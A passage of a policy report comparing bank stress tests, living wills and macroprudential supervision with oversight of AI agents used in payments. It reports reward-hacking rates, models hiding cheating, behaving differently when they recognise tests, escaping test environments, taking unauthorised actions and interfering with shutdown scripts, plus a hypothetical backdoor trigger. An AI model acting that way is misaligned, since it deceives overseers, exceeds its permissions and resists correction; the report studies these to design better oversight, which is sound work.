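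| What counts as failing? | Falling below the minimum ratio | Reaching a threshold, often in the developer's own policy | No agreed level | No agreed level |
| What follows? | A capital requirement set by formula | Whatever that policy provides | The developer decides | The developer or customer decides |

When a capability evaluation tests a dangerous skill, the worrying result is that the agent does the task well. A success shows that the agent has the skill, so it is stronger evidence than a failure, which may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. An agent that is highly capable of a dangerous task may still have a low propensity to do it.

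Adversarial testing looks most like a bank stress test because both apply pressure from outside, but an attacker can try again in ten seconds, while recessions are occasional. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, reports that in a public competition in November 2026, the share of attempts that broke through a model's safeguards ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% for the least. Even at 0.3%, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997^1000). A supervisor would therefore need to know how many attempts the bank lets one customer make before it locks the account.

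A model's propensity to cheat can also distort a measurement of its capability. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so the models solved the tasks honestly only 26.1% of the time. Using the pass rate as a measure of hacking skill would have overstated that skill by more than half.

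### Gray Swan's cheating rates as a pass mark

Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the check on its work without doing what the task was for. Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with a reward-hacking test of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and that each model tries every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

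Some of the scores below come directly from Gray Swan, and the others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
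| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Suppose a bank supervisor barred banks from giving payment access to any agent whose model cheats in more than 5% of these runs. Astra and Fable would pass, and Neon would fail.

The rule would have some basis. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, and a bank that chose the model at the bottom of the table for its refund desk should have to explain the choice. A supervisor should also look at each model instead of relying on the developer's reputation, because models from the same developer can differ widely. Google DeepMind's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and it released Neon and Hydrogen within a week of each other.

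But each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4% and pass under the rule. Another model that cheats a little in all of them could score 6% and fail. If the first model's bad scenario involved altering payment records, the supervisor would have approved the wrong model. The score also gives every cheat the same weight, whether the agent skipped a tedious check or destroyed another team's work, whereas a bank stress test adds up losses in dollars.

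The bank also can't multiply 0.8% by its 10,000 daily requests and expect its agent to cheat 80 times a day, because Gray Swan's scenarios cover a different mix of work from refunds and the bank's agent has its own instructions and tools. Instructions alone can change the rate a lot. In the Dreadnode study, telling models not to cheat and spelling out the consequences cut their cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. An older comparison on LessWrong, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, describes such tests as noisy and easy to game because small changes in wording affected the models' behavior so much. A supervisor would at least have to use the same wording in every test, and the result would then hold only for that wording.

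Somebody also has to judge whether an agent cheated, and the agent's own account is unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspectors and AI judges can also be unreliable, and instead builds loopholes into the tasks that a program can detect an agent using. This makes the count of cheating dependable for the planted loopholes. Tests of an agent working alone may also underestimate cheating in teams, since *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents copy one another's cheating.

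The supervisor could make better use of the score by treating it as a reason to ask questions. A bank whose model scored above 5% would have to show its results scenario by scenario, explain which scenarios resemble its own use, and rerun those with its own instructions and permissions. A bank whose model scored below 5% would still have to do the rerun before letting the agent handle large payments.

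### An agent has no unemployment rate

The Federal Reserve can test a bank with a short list of variables because a bank's losses depend on them. When unemployment rises, more people miss payments on mortgages, credit cards and car loans, and decades of data show roughly how many more. Shocks can also be ranked by severity. A bank that could survive 10% unemployment would very probably survive 8%, so one severe scenario covers a range of milder ones.

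A general-purpose agent has no such list. A tester can make its work harder by sending hostile messages, breaking one of its tools, giving it a longer task or replacing its model, but nobody knows how much each of these raises the chance of a serious mistake. These difficulties also don't fall in order from mild to severe. An agent may resist an expert attacker and then refund the wrong person because a customer wrote the date in an unusual format. Passing a hard test is therefore much weaker evidence that an agent will pass easier ones than it would be for a bank.

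The difficulties may also matter only in combination. Twenty conditions that are each either present or absent make more than a million combinations (2^20), and twenty is a small number for an agent that reads free text and writes code. The Levy Economics Institute complains that even a test whose variables everybody knows leaves out one combination, high unemployment with high interest rates.

The bank can avoid part of this problem by testing how much its controls would let it lose. Suppose fraudsters send 50,000 false complaints in a day, just after the supplier has installed a new version of the model, and no employee notices for 12 hours. Nobody can predict how many of the complaints the agent would accept. But if the payment system caps the agent at $20,000 an hour, the bank loses at most $240,000 in that time. The supervisor could write this scenario, apply it to every bank that uses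 such agents, and compare each bank's maximum loss with its capital. This would be a stress test in the banking sense, and would also identify any bank that had no cap.

A bank stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe scenario. An AI developer can't produce an equivalent figure, because it sells one model to thousands of firms with different permissions and can't add up what all of them could lose. A supervisor could still write a set of scenarios and require every developer to run them, which would stop companies from choosing the tests their own models pass. The results would be a sample of how the models behave under pressure, but the supervisor couldn't use them to estimate the total loss in the worst case.

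### Models that recognise a test

A borrower who would default at 10% unemployment does not know that the Federal Reserve is running a test. Bank managers do know and may rearrange the bank's assets beforehand, but the test then applies to assets the bank really holds. An AI model takes part in its own test and may behave differently because it is being tested.

Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one random transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. People would do so 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

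By 2026 some models were recognising particular tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from a research institute that has long warned of dangerous AI, recounts an Anthropic finding from March. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which published benchmark it was being given, then found the answers online. When this happens in a capability test, the score no longer measures the intended skill.

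Propensity tests are less reliable if models behave differently when they recognise a test, and there is evidence that they can. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied models trained not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. It found that the models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not. Part of the improvement after training may therefore have come from models noticing the test. The experiment covered only a few models and one kind of misbehaviour, so supervisors can't use it to correct other scores. If a test shows a cheating rate of 0.8%, a supervisor can't tell whether the rate in real work would be 0.8% or 3%.

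The mistake can also go the other way, with worse results. The Claude models that reached real outside systems in Anthropic's security tests had been told that they were in a simulation. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents built on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation. A bank stress test is a calculation and can't cause the recession it describes, but testing an agent involves running it, so a severe test needs secure containment.

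### Secrecy, real cases, internals and surprise

Keeping the scenarios secret is the most obvious remedy, and the case for secrecy is stronger for AI than for banks. A bank that learns the scenario may exploit errors in the test's models, but it can also improve its result by selling its riskiest property loans, which makes it safer. A developer that learns the scenarios can train its model on them, and the model may then behave well in those 25 situations and no better anywhere else. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

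Developers would make the same complaint about fairness as the banks. A developer that lost a large contract over a secret test would want to know what its model had done, and might sue as the banks did. In August 2026 the US government announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but did not release it publicly, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). That is more secrecy than a supervisor needs. A supervisor could publish what it tests for, how it scores the results and what follows from a bad one, and keep only the scenarios secret. It could show a developer the full record of any run its model failed, and then retire that scenario, although writing replacements would cost money.

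Even if a scenario is kept secret, a model may recognize it as artificial, for example because the office is suspiciously tidy and a temptation is in plain view. Tests built from real use reduce this problem. When the bank reruns a real complaint with one fact changed, as an examiner might ask it to, almost everything the model reads is genuine. The test becomes less realistic over a long task, because the copy has to invent a reply each time the agent does something that the real record doesn't contain. Most past cases are also ordinary, which makes them a poor source of severe scenarios. A tester could combine the two approaches by adding an invented shock, such as the 50,000 false complaints, to a real day's messages.

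Testers with access to a model's internals can suppress patterns associated with recognising tests and see whether its behaviour changes, a check no bank supervisor has ever had. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the system card (2025) reports that misbehaviour became somewhat more common in some tests. If the rate of misbehaviour hardly changes, the original score deserves more confidence, but a rise from 1% to 10% would mean the score was misleading. The method is still crude, because suppressing a pattern may disturb other things the model does, and testers can't be sure they have found every pattern involved. It also requires the developer's cooperation or a legal right to the weights, so the bank's examiner could not use it.

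The Federal Reserve applies its market shock to the positions that trading banks held on a date that changes every year, which makes it hard for a bank to adjust its positions for the test. In 2025 the Fed proposed to widen the range of possible dates. An unannounced test would likewise stop a developer from submitting a specially prepared version of its model. But the model could still recognize the test from what it reads, so the test also has to arrive through the same channel as real work and look the same.

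A bank can test an agent realistically at its refund desk by slipping a few invented complaints into each day's real ones, with the payment system set to block any money the agent tries to send on them. If the agent can't tell the two apart, its behaviour on the invented complaints is good evidence about how it handles the real ones. The bank couldn't safely use this method to test whether the agent would leak the customer database, because if the block failed, the leak would be real. It would have to run that test in a sealed copy of its systems, where the agent is more likely to notice that it is being tested. Because the most realistic tests are limited to mistakes the bank could tolerate, a supervisor should put less weight on a passed test as the harm being tested for gets worse.

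## Living wills: planning the shutdown before the failure

Capital buffers and stress tests make bank failures less likely, but some banks fail anyway. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, it had no plan for failure, and its administrators spent years working out which of its thousands of subsidiaries owned what. Congress responded in 2010 by requiring large banks to write resolution plans, or living wills, while they are still healthy.

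### What a plan contains

Each bank must describe a strategy for its "rapid and orderly resolution" under bankruptcy law (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans*, 2016). The plan identifies the bank's critical operations, meaning those whose sudden end could threaten US financial stability. Clearing payments for other banks would count, but a profitable credit card business might not, because its customers could get cards elsewhere.

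The bank then maps what each critical operation depends on, including subsidiaries, staff, software and outside suppliers. If the programmers who maintain the payment system all work for a subsidiary that would go bankrupt early, the system could stop even though the subsidiary that owns it has plenty of money. The bank can prevent this by moving the programmers to another subsidiary, or by setting aside enough money to pay them through a wind-down.

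The bank next chooses a wind-down strategy. Most of the largest US banks have chosen one in which only the parent company enters bankruptcy. Before filing, the parent passes its spare money to its main subsidiaries, which stay open until someone buys them or winds them down. The bank therefore has to estimate how much capital and cash each subsidiary would need.

A plan also names the executives responsible for decisions and sets triggers, such as a certain fall in available cash, at which the board must meet and consider bankruptcy. Without a trigger, directors may keep hoping for good news until they have spent the money needed to carry out the strategy.

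### How supervisors reject a plan

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the plans of the largest banks. If they jointly find that a plan is not credible, or would not lead to an orderly bankruptcy, they list its deficiencies and set a deadline for correcting them. If only one agency finds this, the problem counts as a shortcoming, which the bank does not have to fix until its next full plan.

In April 2016 the agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* shows that the FDIC alone rejected Goldman Sachs's plan and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's. Because the rule required both agencies to agree, neither bank had to meet the October deadline set for the other five.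 Citigroup's plan had shortcomings, but neither agency rejected it.

A bank that misses the deadline to correct its plan can face higher capital or cash requirements, or limits on its growth and activities. If it has not corrected the deficiencies after two years of these penalties, the agencies can make it sell parts of its business. Four of the five banks corrected their plans in time and Wells Fargo did not, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators Issue Determinations on Revised SIFI Resolution Plans* (2016). The agencies barred Wells Fargo from setting up foreign banks or buying non-bank companies, and it produced an acceptable plan within months.

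Regreport.info's *Four big banks' 'living wills' (out of eight) still need work* (2017) reports that by December 2017 the agencies were no longer rejecting any of the eight plans, although four still needed work. The banks had made real changes, such as moving staff and cash to the subsidiaries that would need them. They had probably also learned what reviewers wanted to read. Because none of the eight banks has failed since, reviewers cannot fully tell how much of the improvement came from better preparation and how much from better writing.

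### The failures of 2023

SVB filed its first resolution plan with the FDIC in December 2022 and failed in March 2023. The FDIC had no time to review the plan and make the bank improve it. SVB failed on a Friday morning, and the FDIC could not find an acceptable buyer over the weekend. It then moved SVB's deposits and loans into a bridge bank, a temporary bank that the FDIC controls, and sold most of it to First Citizens Bank two weeks later. Customers could use their accounts on Monday, so the critical operations survived. But the government had to guarantee the uninsured deposits, which is the kind of rescue a living will is supposed to make unnecessary. The FDIC put the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion.

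Credit Suisse is a harder case for living wills because Swiss authorities had worked on its plan for years and had the legal documents ready. The plan would have wiped out the shareholders and turned a large amount of the bank's debt into new capital. On 19 March 2023 the authorities instead arranged a sale to its rival UBS for 3 billion Swiss francs, with emergency loans and a government guarantee against some losses. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said soon afterwards that following the plan had been legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. International regulators who reviewed the case later judged that the plan could have worked. Nobody can settle the disagreement, but the officials deciding that weekend did not trust the plan enough to use it during a market panic.

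Both cases suggest that the preparations in a living will are more useful than the steps it lays out. Separable subsidiaries and records that a buyer can read help with almost any rescue, including one that nobody planned. The FDIC moved in this direction in 2025, when it stopped requiring large banks to describe a hypothetical failure and concentrated on information that would help it sell a bank quickly.

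### Two plans with the same name

A living will for AI could mean a continuity plan or a withdrawal plan. A continuity plan keeps a model available after its developer goes bankrupt, so that customers have time to move. A withdrawal plan stops a dangerous model while its developer is solvent and may well want to keep selling it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* translates living wills into "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans", which are withdrawal plans. A bank's living will is closer to a continuity plan, since its main purpose is to keep critical operations going.

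| | Continuity plan | Withdrawal plan |
|---|---|---|
| What has gone wrong | The developer has no money | The model is dangerous |
| Aim | Keep the model running | Stop every copy |
| Time available | Months, if someone pays the bills | Minutes or hours |
| Spare copies of the model | Useful | Harmful |
| Who may resist | Creditors, who want to save money | The developer and its customers |

Preparing for a developer's bankruptcy can make it harder to shut down a dangerous model. Suppose a group of banks persuades the developer to leave a copy of its model's weights with a trustee, who would release them to the banks if the developer went bankrupt. Software buyers have long used this arrangement, called escrow. If the model later proved dangerous, the developer would have to withdraw copies from every bank that received one. A contract that requires the developer to give six months' notice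 before ending the service would also make a shutdown harder.

The plans conflict if a dangerous model causes the bankruptcy. Suppose an agent's mistakes lead to legal damages the developer can't pay. The model may be the most valuable thing the company owns, so its creditors will want to keep selling access to it or sell the weights to the highest bidder. A bankruptcy court's main job is to treat the creditors fairly, so a legislature would have to say in advance that a safety order takes priority over their claims.

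### Keeping a bankrupt developer's model running

An AI developer's critical operation would be answering customers' requests. This depends on rented chips, the model weights, the engineers who keep the service running and the staff who watch for attacks. Training new models is not critical in this sense, and an administrator could stop it at once.

That makes it more affordable to keep the service running than it may seem. Suppose the service costs $300 million a month to run, customers pay $250 million a month for it, and banks need six months to move. The plan must cover the remaining $50 million a month, or $300 million in total, plus bonuses to keep the engineers from leaving. If the fees cover the running costs, the plan mainly needs to provide cash for the first few weeks, because the companies that rent out the chips may refuse to supply a bankrupt customer on credit.

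For a bank, the FDIC would supply most of this. It can take control on the day a bank closes, keep contracts in force, draw on its insurance fund and run a bridge bank for two years or longer. No authority has these powers over an AI developer. A legislature could grant them and charge developers for a fund, but finding staff would be harder. The FDIC employs people who have closed many banks, and one bank's ledgers look much like another's. A frontier model may depend on a few hundred engineers, whom competitors could hire within a week.

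Regulators have so far approached continuity from the customer's side. In 2026, examiners asked US banks about contingency plans, and one of The Daily Record's sources said the questions included exit strategies for a safety breach in a vendor's system. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, goes further. For technology that supports a critical or important function, a firm must have a documented and tested exit plan. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move its data and services to another supplier or in-house. Its contract must also require the old supplier to continue the service during a transition period.

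The EU's Data Act adds rights for cloud customers in general. A supplier can't demand more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch, and must normally complete the move within 30 days. It is less clear how much this helps a bank replace an AI agent. The bank can export its records and instructions in 30 days, but instructions that work well on one model may work badly on another, and the validators need to run new trials.

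These rules suit a bank making an orderly exit from a working supplier. They are weaker if the supplier is bankrupt, because a contract can't make it pay for electricity. They could do harm if the model is dangerous, because the supplier must keep providing it during the transition period even though the bank urgently needs to stop using it.

### Withdrawing a model that 400 firms use

Suppose the developer discovers a fault in the model behind the bank's refund agent. When a message contains a certain ordinary-looking phrase, the agent sends money to an account named in the message and reports that it paid the customer. The developer needs weeks to retrain the model, and 400 firms, including the bank, use it for agents that handle payments.

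Somebody must first decide to stop the model, probably before the evidence is complete. Suppose a day's shutdown would cost everyone involved $40 million in total, and a day's delay would cost them $400 million if criminals already know the phrase. Stopping is then worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that they know it. But the developer might bear $5 million of the cost of a shutdown and only $10 million of the cost of the thefts, in which case it would wait until the chance reached 50%. The plan should therefore fix the threshold in advance, ideally with a supervisor's agreement, and name a person who can give the order at any hour without a board meeting. Contracts should protect the developer from customers' claims if it stops the model in good faith but turns out to be wrong.

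To shut a model down, the developer has to find every running copy. Its own records list the customers who connect directly. Other firms reach the model through a cloud company or a vendor's kit for building agents, and may not know which model they use. Some will be running adapted versions under another name. The developer therefore needs a register of every version and where it runs, and each reseller must agree to pass on an alarm within, say, an hour. Banks need to record the underlying model in their inventories. An inexpensive drill would test these arrangements and reveal gaps before a real failure. For example, if 5% of 400 contact addresses were out of date, 20 firms would not get the message.

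Revoking an agent's credentials takes two actions. The developer can cancel the key that lets the bank's software call the model, which stops the agent from making new decisions. But the agent may have written scripts that run on a timer with their own access to the payment system, and these will keep running until the bank cancels that access. The bank can do this quickly only if each agent has its own login, not shared with employees or other programs, and the bank has kept a list of the scripts the agent wrote. Even then, the agent's access may last until the next morning if the payment system accepts a temporary pass for 12 hours without checking whether anyone has cancelled it.

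None of these controls should depend on the model's cooperation. In experiments by the nonprofit Palisade Research in 2025, some models interfered with a shutdown script so that they could finish a task. If a payment system refuses the agent's login, the model can't interfere with that refusal unless the agent can edit the payment system.

Stopping an agent leaves tasks half-finished. If an agent handles 10,000 five-minute requests spread evenly over a day, about 35 are in progress at any moment. Across 400 firms of the same size, that is about 14,000. A refund may have left one account without reaching another, or the agent may have replaced half of a script. Letting the faulty agent finish would defeat the purpose of the shutdown. The bank needs payment software that either completes a transfer or cancels all of it, a saved copy of every file the agent changes, and a reference number for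 each refund so that nobody pays it again when work resumes. An employee must still review whatever the bank cannot reverse, such as a letter already sent to a customer.

Customers will keep writing while the agent is off. If each request takes a person six minutes, 10,000 requests take 1,000 hours, which is a seven-hour day for about 143 employees. A bank that has kept 20 such employees can handle only 1,400 requests a day, so it should decide beforehand which ones come first. US rules generally give a bank ten business days to investigate a payment error that a customer reports, so many refunds can wait a few days, but a customer with no money for food should not have to wait. The employees also need practice, because people who have only watched an agent for two years may have forgotten how to trace a payment.

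An older model could take over more of the work, but only if the developer still runs it and the bank has tested it with the current instructions and tools. The bank could validate two models from the start and send 5% of its requests to the backup every day. This costs more, but the bank will know the backup works. The bank should also reserve computing capacity, because hundreds of other firms may switch at the same time.

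Finally, everyone involved must preserve evidence. Investigators will need the model's exact weights, the agents' instructions and memory, and the logs. Developers commonly delete business customers' messages after about 30 days, and some contracts don't let them keep any. The contract should therefore allow an automatic hold on deletion once a withdrawal begins, with rules on who may read customers' data. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. That promise would also help investigators. The preserved weights should be kept offline, where no agent can run on them.

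The plan also needs conditions for returning the model to service. At a minimum, the developer should show why the fault occurred and that the new version resists variations on the phrase. The bank would then repeat its own trials before restoring the agent's access to payments.

### Models that developers have taken out of service

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, cited national security without giving details, and barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig,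 reports that Anthropic announced the same day that it had disabled both models for all customers.

The episode shows that a developer can, within hours, withdraw a model it hosts. It also shows that a lack of preparation can make a shutdown broader than the order requires. The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic judged that it had to cut off everyone to comply. The law firm now advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

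Customers had no transition period. A writer at the technology site ServeTheHome was making good progress on a software project with Fable 5 until the withdrawal stopped it. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the older Opus 4.7 and 4.8 models, which were still available, did the work much less accurately. A bank that had moved its refund agent to Fable 5 that week would have had to switch to a weaker model or have employees handle the refunds.

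Access returned in stages. By 27 June the government had cleared Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders, while Fable 5 stayed restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*). Restoring a model to a few closely watched users first would also be sensible after a safety fault.

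This was an easy test because few firms can have depended on models that were a few days old, Anthropic hosted them, and its other models were unaffected. Withdrawing a model that had been inside 400 payment systems for a year would be much harder.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model for safety reasons, after the update made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April, which took about a day. Most of the delay came before the decision to reverse the update, but the technical work still took longer than an agent would need to empty a payment account.

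A developer can avoid these difficulties by not releasing the model. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Customers had not started using the model, so none lost a service. But a developer may already use an unreleased model for its own research, so it needs a withdrawal plan for that model too.

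### Promises to pause and orders to stop

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies made a general commitment not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* argues that a formal equivalent of a resolution plan has become more necessary since Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause in February 2026. Even the earlier commitments mostly covered when a company would stop. A bank also needs to know how the company would stop, including what would happen to 35 half-finished refunds, which a promise to pause training doesn't cover.

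Governments are considering whether to require that AI systems can be shut down. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the bill before the new members take their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

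In California, Governor Gavin Newsom returned to the idea of AI shutdown rules in September, two years after vetoing SB 1047, a bill that included them (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). He then appointed expert advisers, including Jason Goldman, who counted "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the governor released recommendations in November that would let state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown.

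New York has only discussed a kill switch. Governor Kathy Hochul said in September that the state could look into safeguards such as this one (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A separate bill, the TERMINATOR Act, would extend the state's AI law (Clark, 2026, *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*). The existing law requires large developers to register with the new oversight office, which will at least give officials a list to start from.

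Giving officials the power to order a shutdown would help because the developer's interests differ most from the public's on the decision to shut down. But an official who orders a model off without knowing that 400 firms use it for payments could cause the kind of disruption that bank living wills are meant to prevent. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and its shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled. Supervisors could reduce the risk of disruption by requiring a dependency map from every developer that falls under a kill-switch law, and by rejecting weak maps, as the bank agencies rejected weak living wills in 2016. They should judge shutdown plans mainly by drills. A developer could, for example, switch off an older model for an hour at an agreed time and report which customers' services failed.

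### What a plan cannot reach

A developer that has published a model's weights can't switch off other people's copies. It can warn users, ask websites to remove the files and stop issuing updates, but a criminal has no reason to comply. A withdrawal plan for such a model has to work through the firms that use it. This could succeed at banks, since an examiner can press a bank to remove the model from its payment system wherever the weights came from, but copies outside supervised firms would keep running. The decision to publish weights therefore deserves more scrutiny than the decision to offer a hosted model, which the developer can later withdraw.

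A substitute model may have the same fault. An older model from the same developer probably learned from much of the same data, so a phrase that triggers the fault in the new model may also trigger it in the old one. A rival's model is a better choice, but it could have the fault too. Before switching, the bank should test the substitute on the cases that exposed the fault, which it can do in minutes if the developer shares them securely. If the substitute also fails, employees will have to do the work, so the plan should state the minimum service they can provide without any AI.

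A plan's most serious weakness may be the time it takes to start. Suppose it takes 10 minutes to notice the fault, an hour to decide, an hour to reach the firms and 30 minutes to cancel credentials, or 2 hours and 40 minutes in all. A faulty agent that sends a $500 refund every two seconds can lose $900,000 an hour. Over that time, the loss would be $2.4 million at one bank and $960 million at all 400 firms. A limit of $20,000 an hour in each payment system would keep the total loss to about $21 million while people carry out the plan.

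Automatic shutdowns could shorten the delay. A bank can program its payment system to suspend an agent whose refunds suddenly triple, without a meeting or telephone call. Some alarms will be false, so the suspension should be narrow and easy to reverse, perhaps pausing new payments while the agent continues to answer questions. Automatic shutdowns work for faults that change a number the bank already monitors. But if an agent copies customers' records to a stranger, the transfer may take seconds and look like ordinary work, and a shutdown an hour later would only prevent further leaks.

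## Overseeing shared suppliers and systemically important firms

When 400 firms use one model for payments, each firm's examiner can assess how a fault in the model would affect that firm, but no examiner is responsible for assessing the effect on all 400. Bank supervision had a similar gap before the 2008 financial crisis. It was mostly microprudential, meaning it aimed to keep each bank safe. Macroprudential supervision, which aims to keep the whole financial system working, received much more attention after the crisis.

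Protecting each bank and protecting the financial system can conflict. A bank that sells its bonds in a falling market protects itself from further losses, and its examiner would probably approve. But if 50 banks sell the same bonds on the same morning, the price collapses and they all end up weaker, as do banks that never sold.

### Why each firm's own checks miss a shared fault

Suppose each of the 400 firms has correctly established that its refund agent has a 1% chance of failing badly on any given day. If the firms use unrelated systems, about four agents fail on an average day, and the chance that 20 or more fail on the same day is less than 1 in 100 million. If the failures come from faults in one shared model, no agents fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 400 fail on the other day. The average is still four a day, and each firm's validators would still report 1%. But four firms can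 borrow staff or switch to a backup model much more easily than 400 can on the same day.

Banks can end up relying on the same model by each making a sensible choice. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a scoring rule can look best to every firm and still leave society worse off when they all use it, because they make the same mistakes. For example, suppose model A catches 95% of fraudulent complaints and model B catches 93%, so every bank picks A. A fraudster who finds wording that gets past A can then use it at every bank. If some banks had used B, they would probably have stopped it. But no single bank has a good enough reason to give up two percentage points for the sake of the others.

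Separate examinations may not produce comparable results. An opinion piece in The Recursive describes two hypothetical European banks that use the same model to detect money laundering and comply with the same laws. One supervisory team concentrates on the bank's dependence on its supplier and the other on validation and human oversight, so they reach different conclusions. The piece proposes a common method of assessment, which would make the two reports comparable, but somebody would still have to add up the risks across banks.

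### Evidence that models fail together

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents built on the same model make the same mistakes. Ten agents forecast the answers to 50 questions in a simulated market. The correlation between two agents' errors averaged 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they are always wrong together. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent forecasters that *n* agents are worth:

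effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For ten agents, this gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent agents. By the same formula, 400 agents would be equivalent to only about 1.5. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone, which was right 70.2% of the time.

Using several suppliers reduces the risk of shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one dataset, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

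These results come from forecasting and test questions, and in other settings copies of one model may disagree. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund. Investors that used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error, all withdrew even when the fund was sound, because losses during training had taught them to avoid staying invested. Investors run by copies of one language model never withdrew from a sound fund. When the fund's condition was middling, they formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some stayed and some left. But when each received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their beliefs converged and they acted alike.

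A supervisor therefore can't tell how closely agents will move together just by counting how many share a model, because that also depends on the task and on what the agents read.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also fail together because they copy one another. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricking the test and told agents to report any problem they could not solve as specified.

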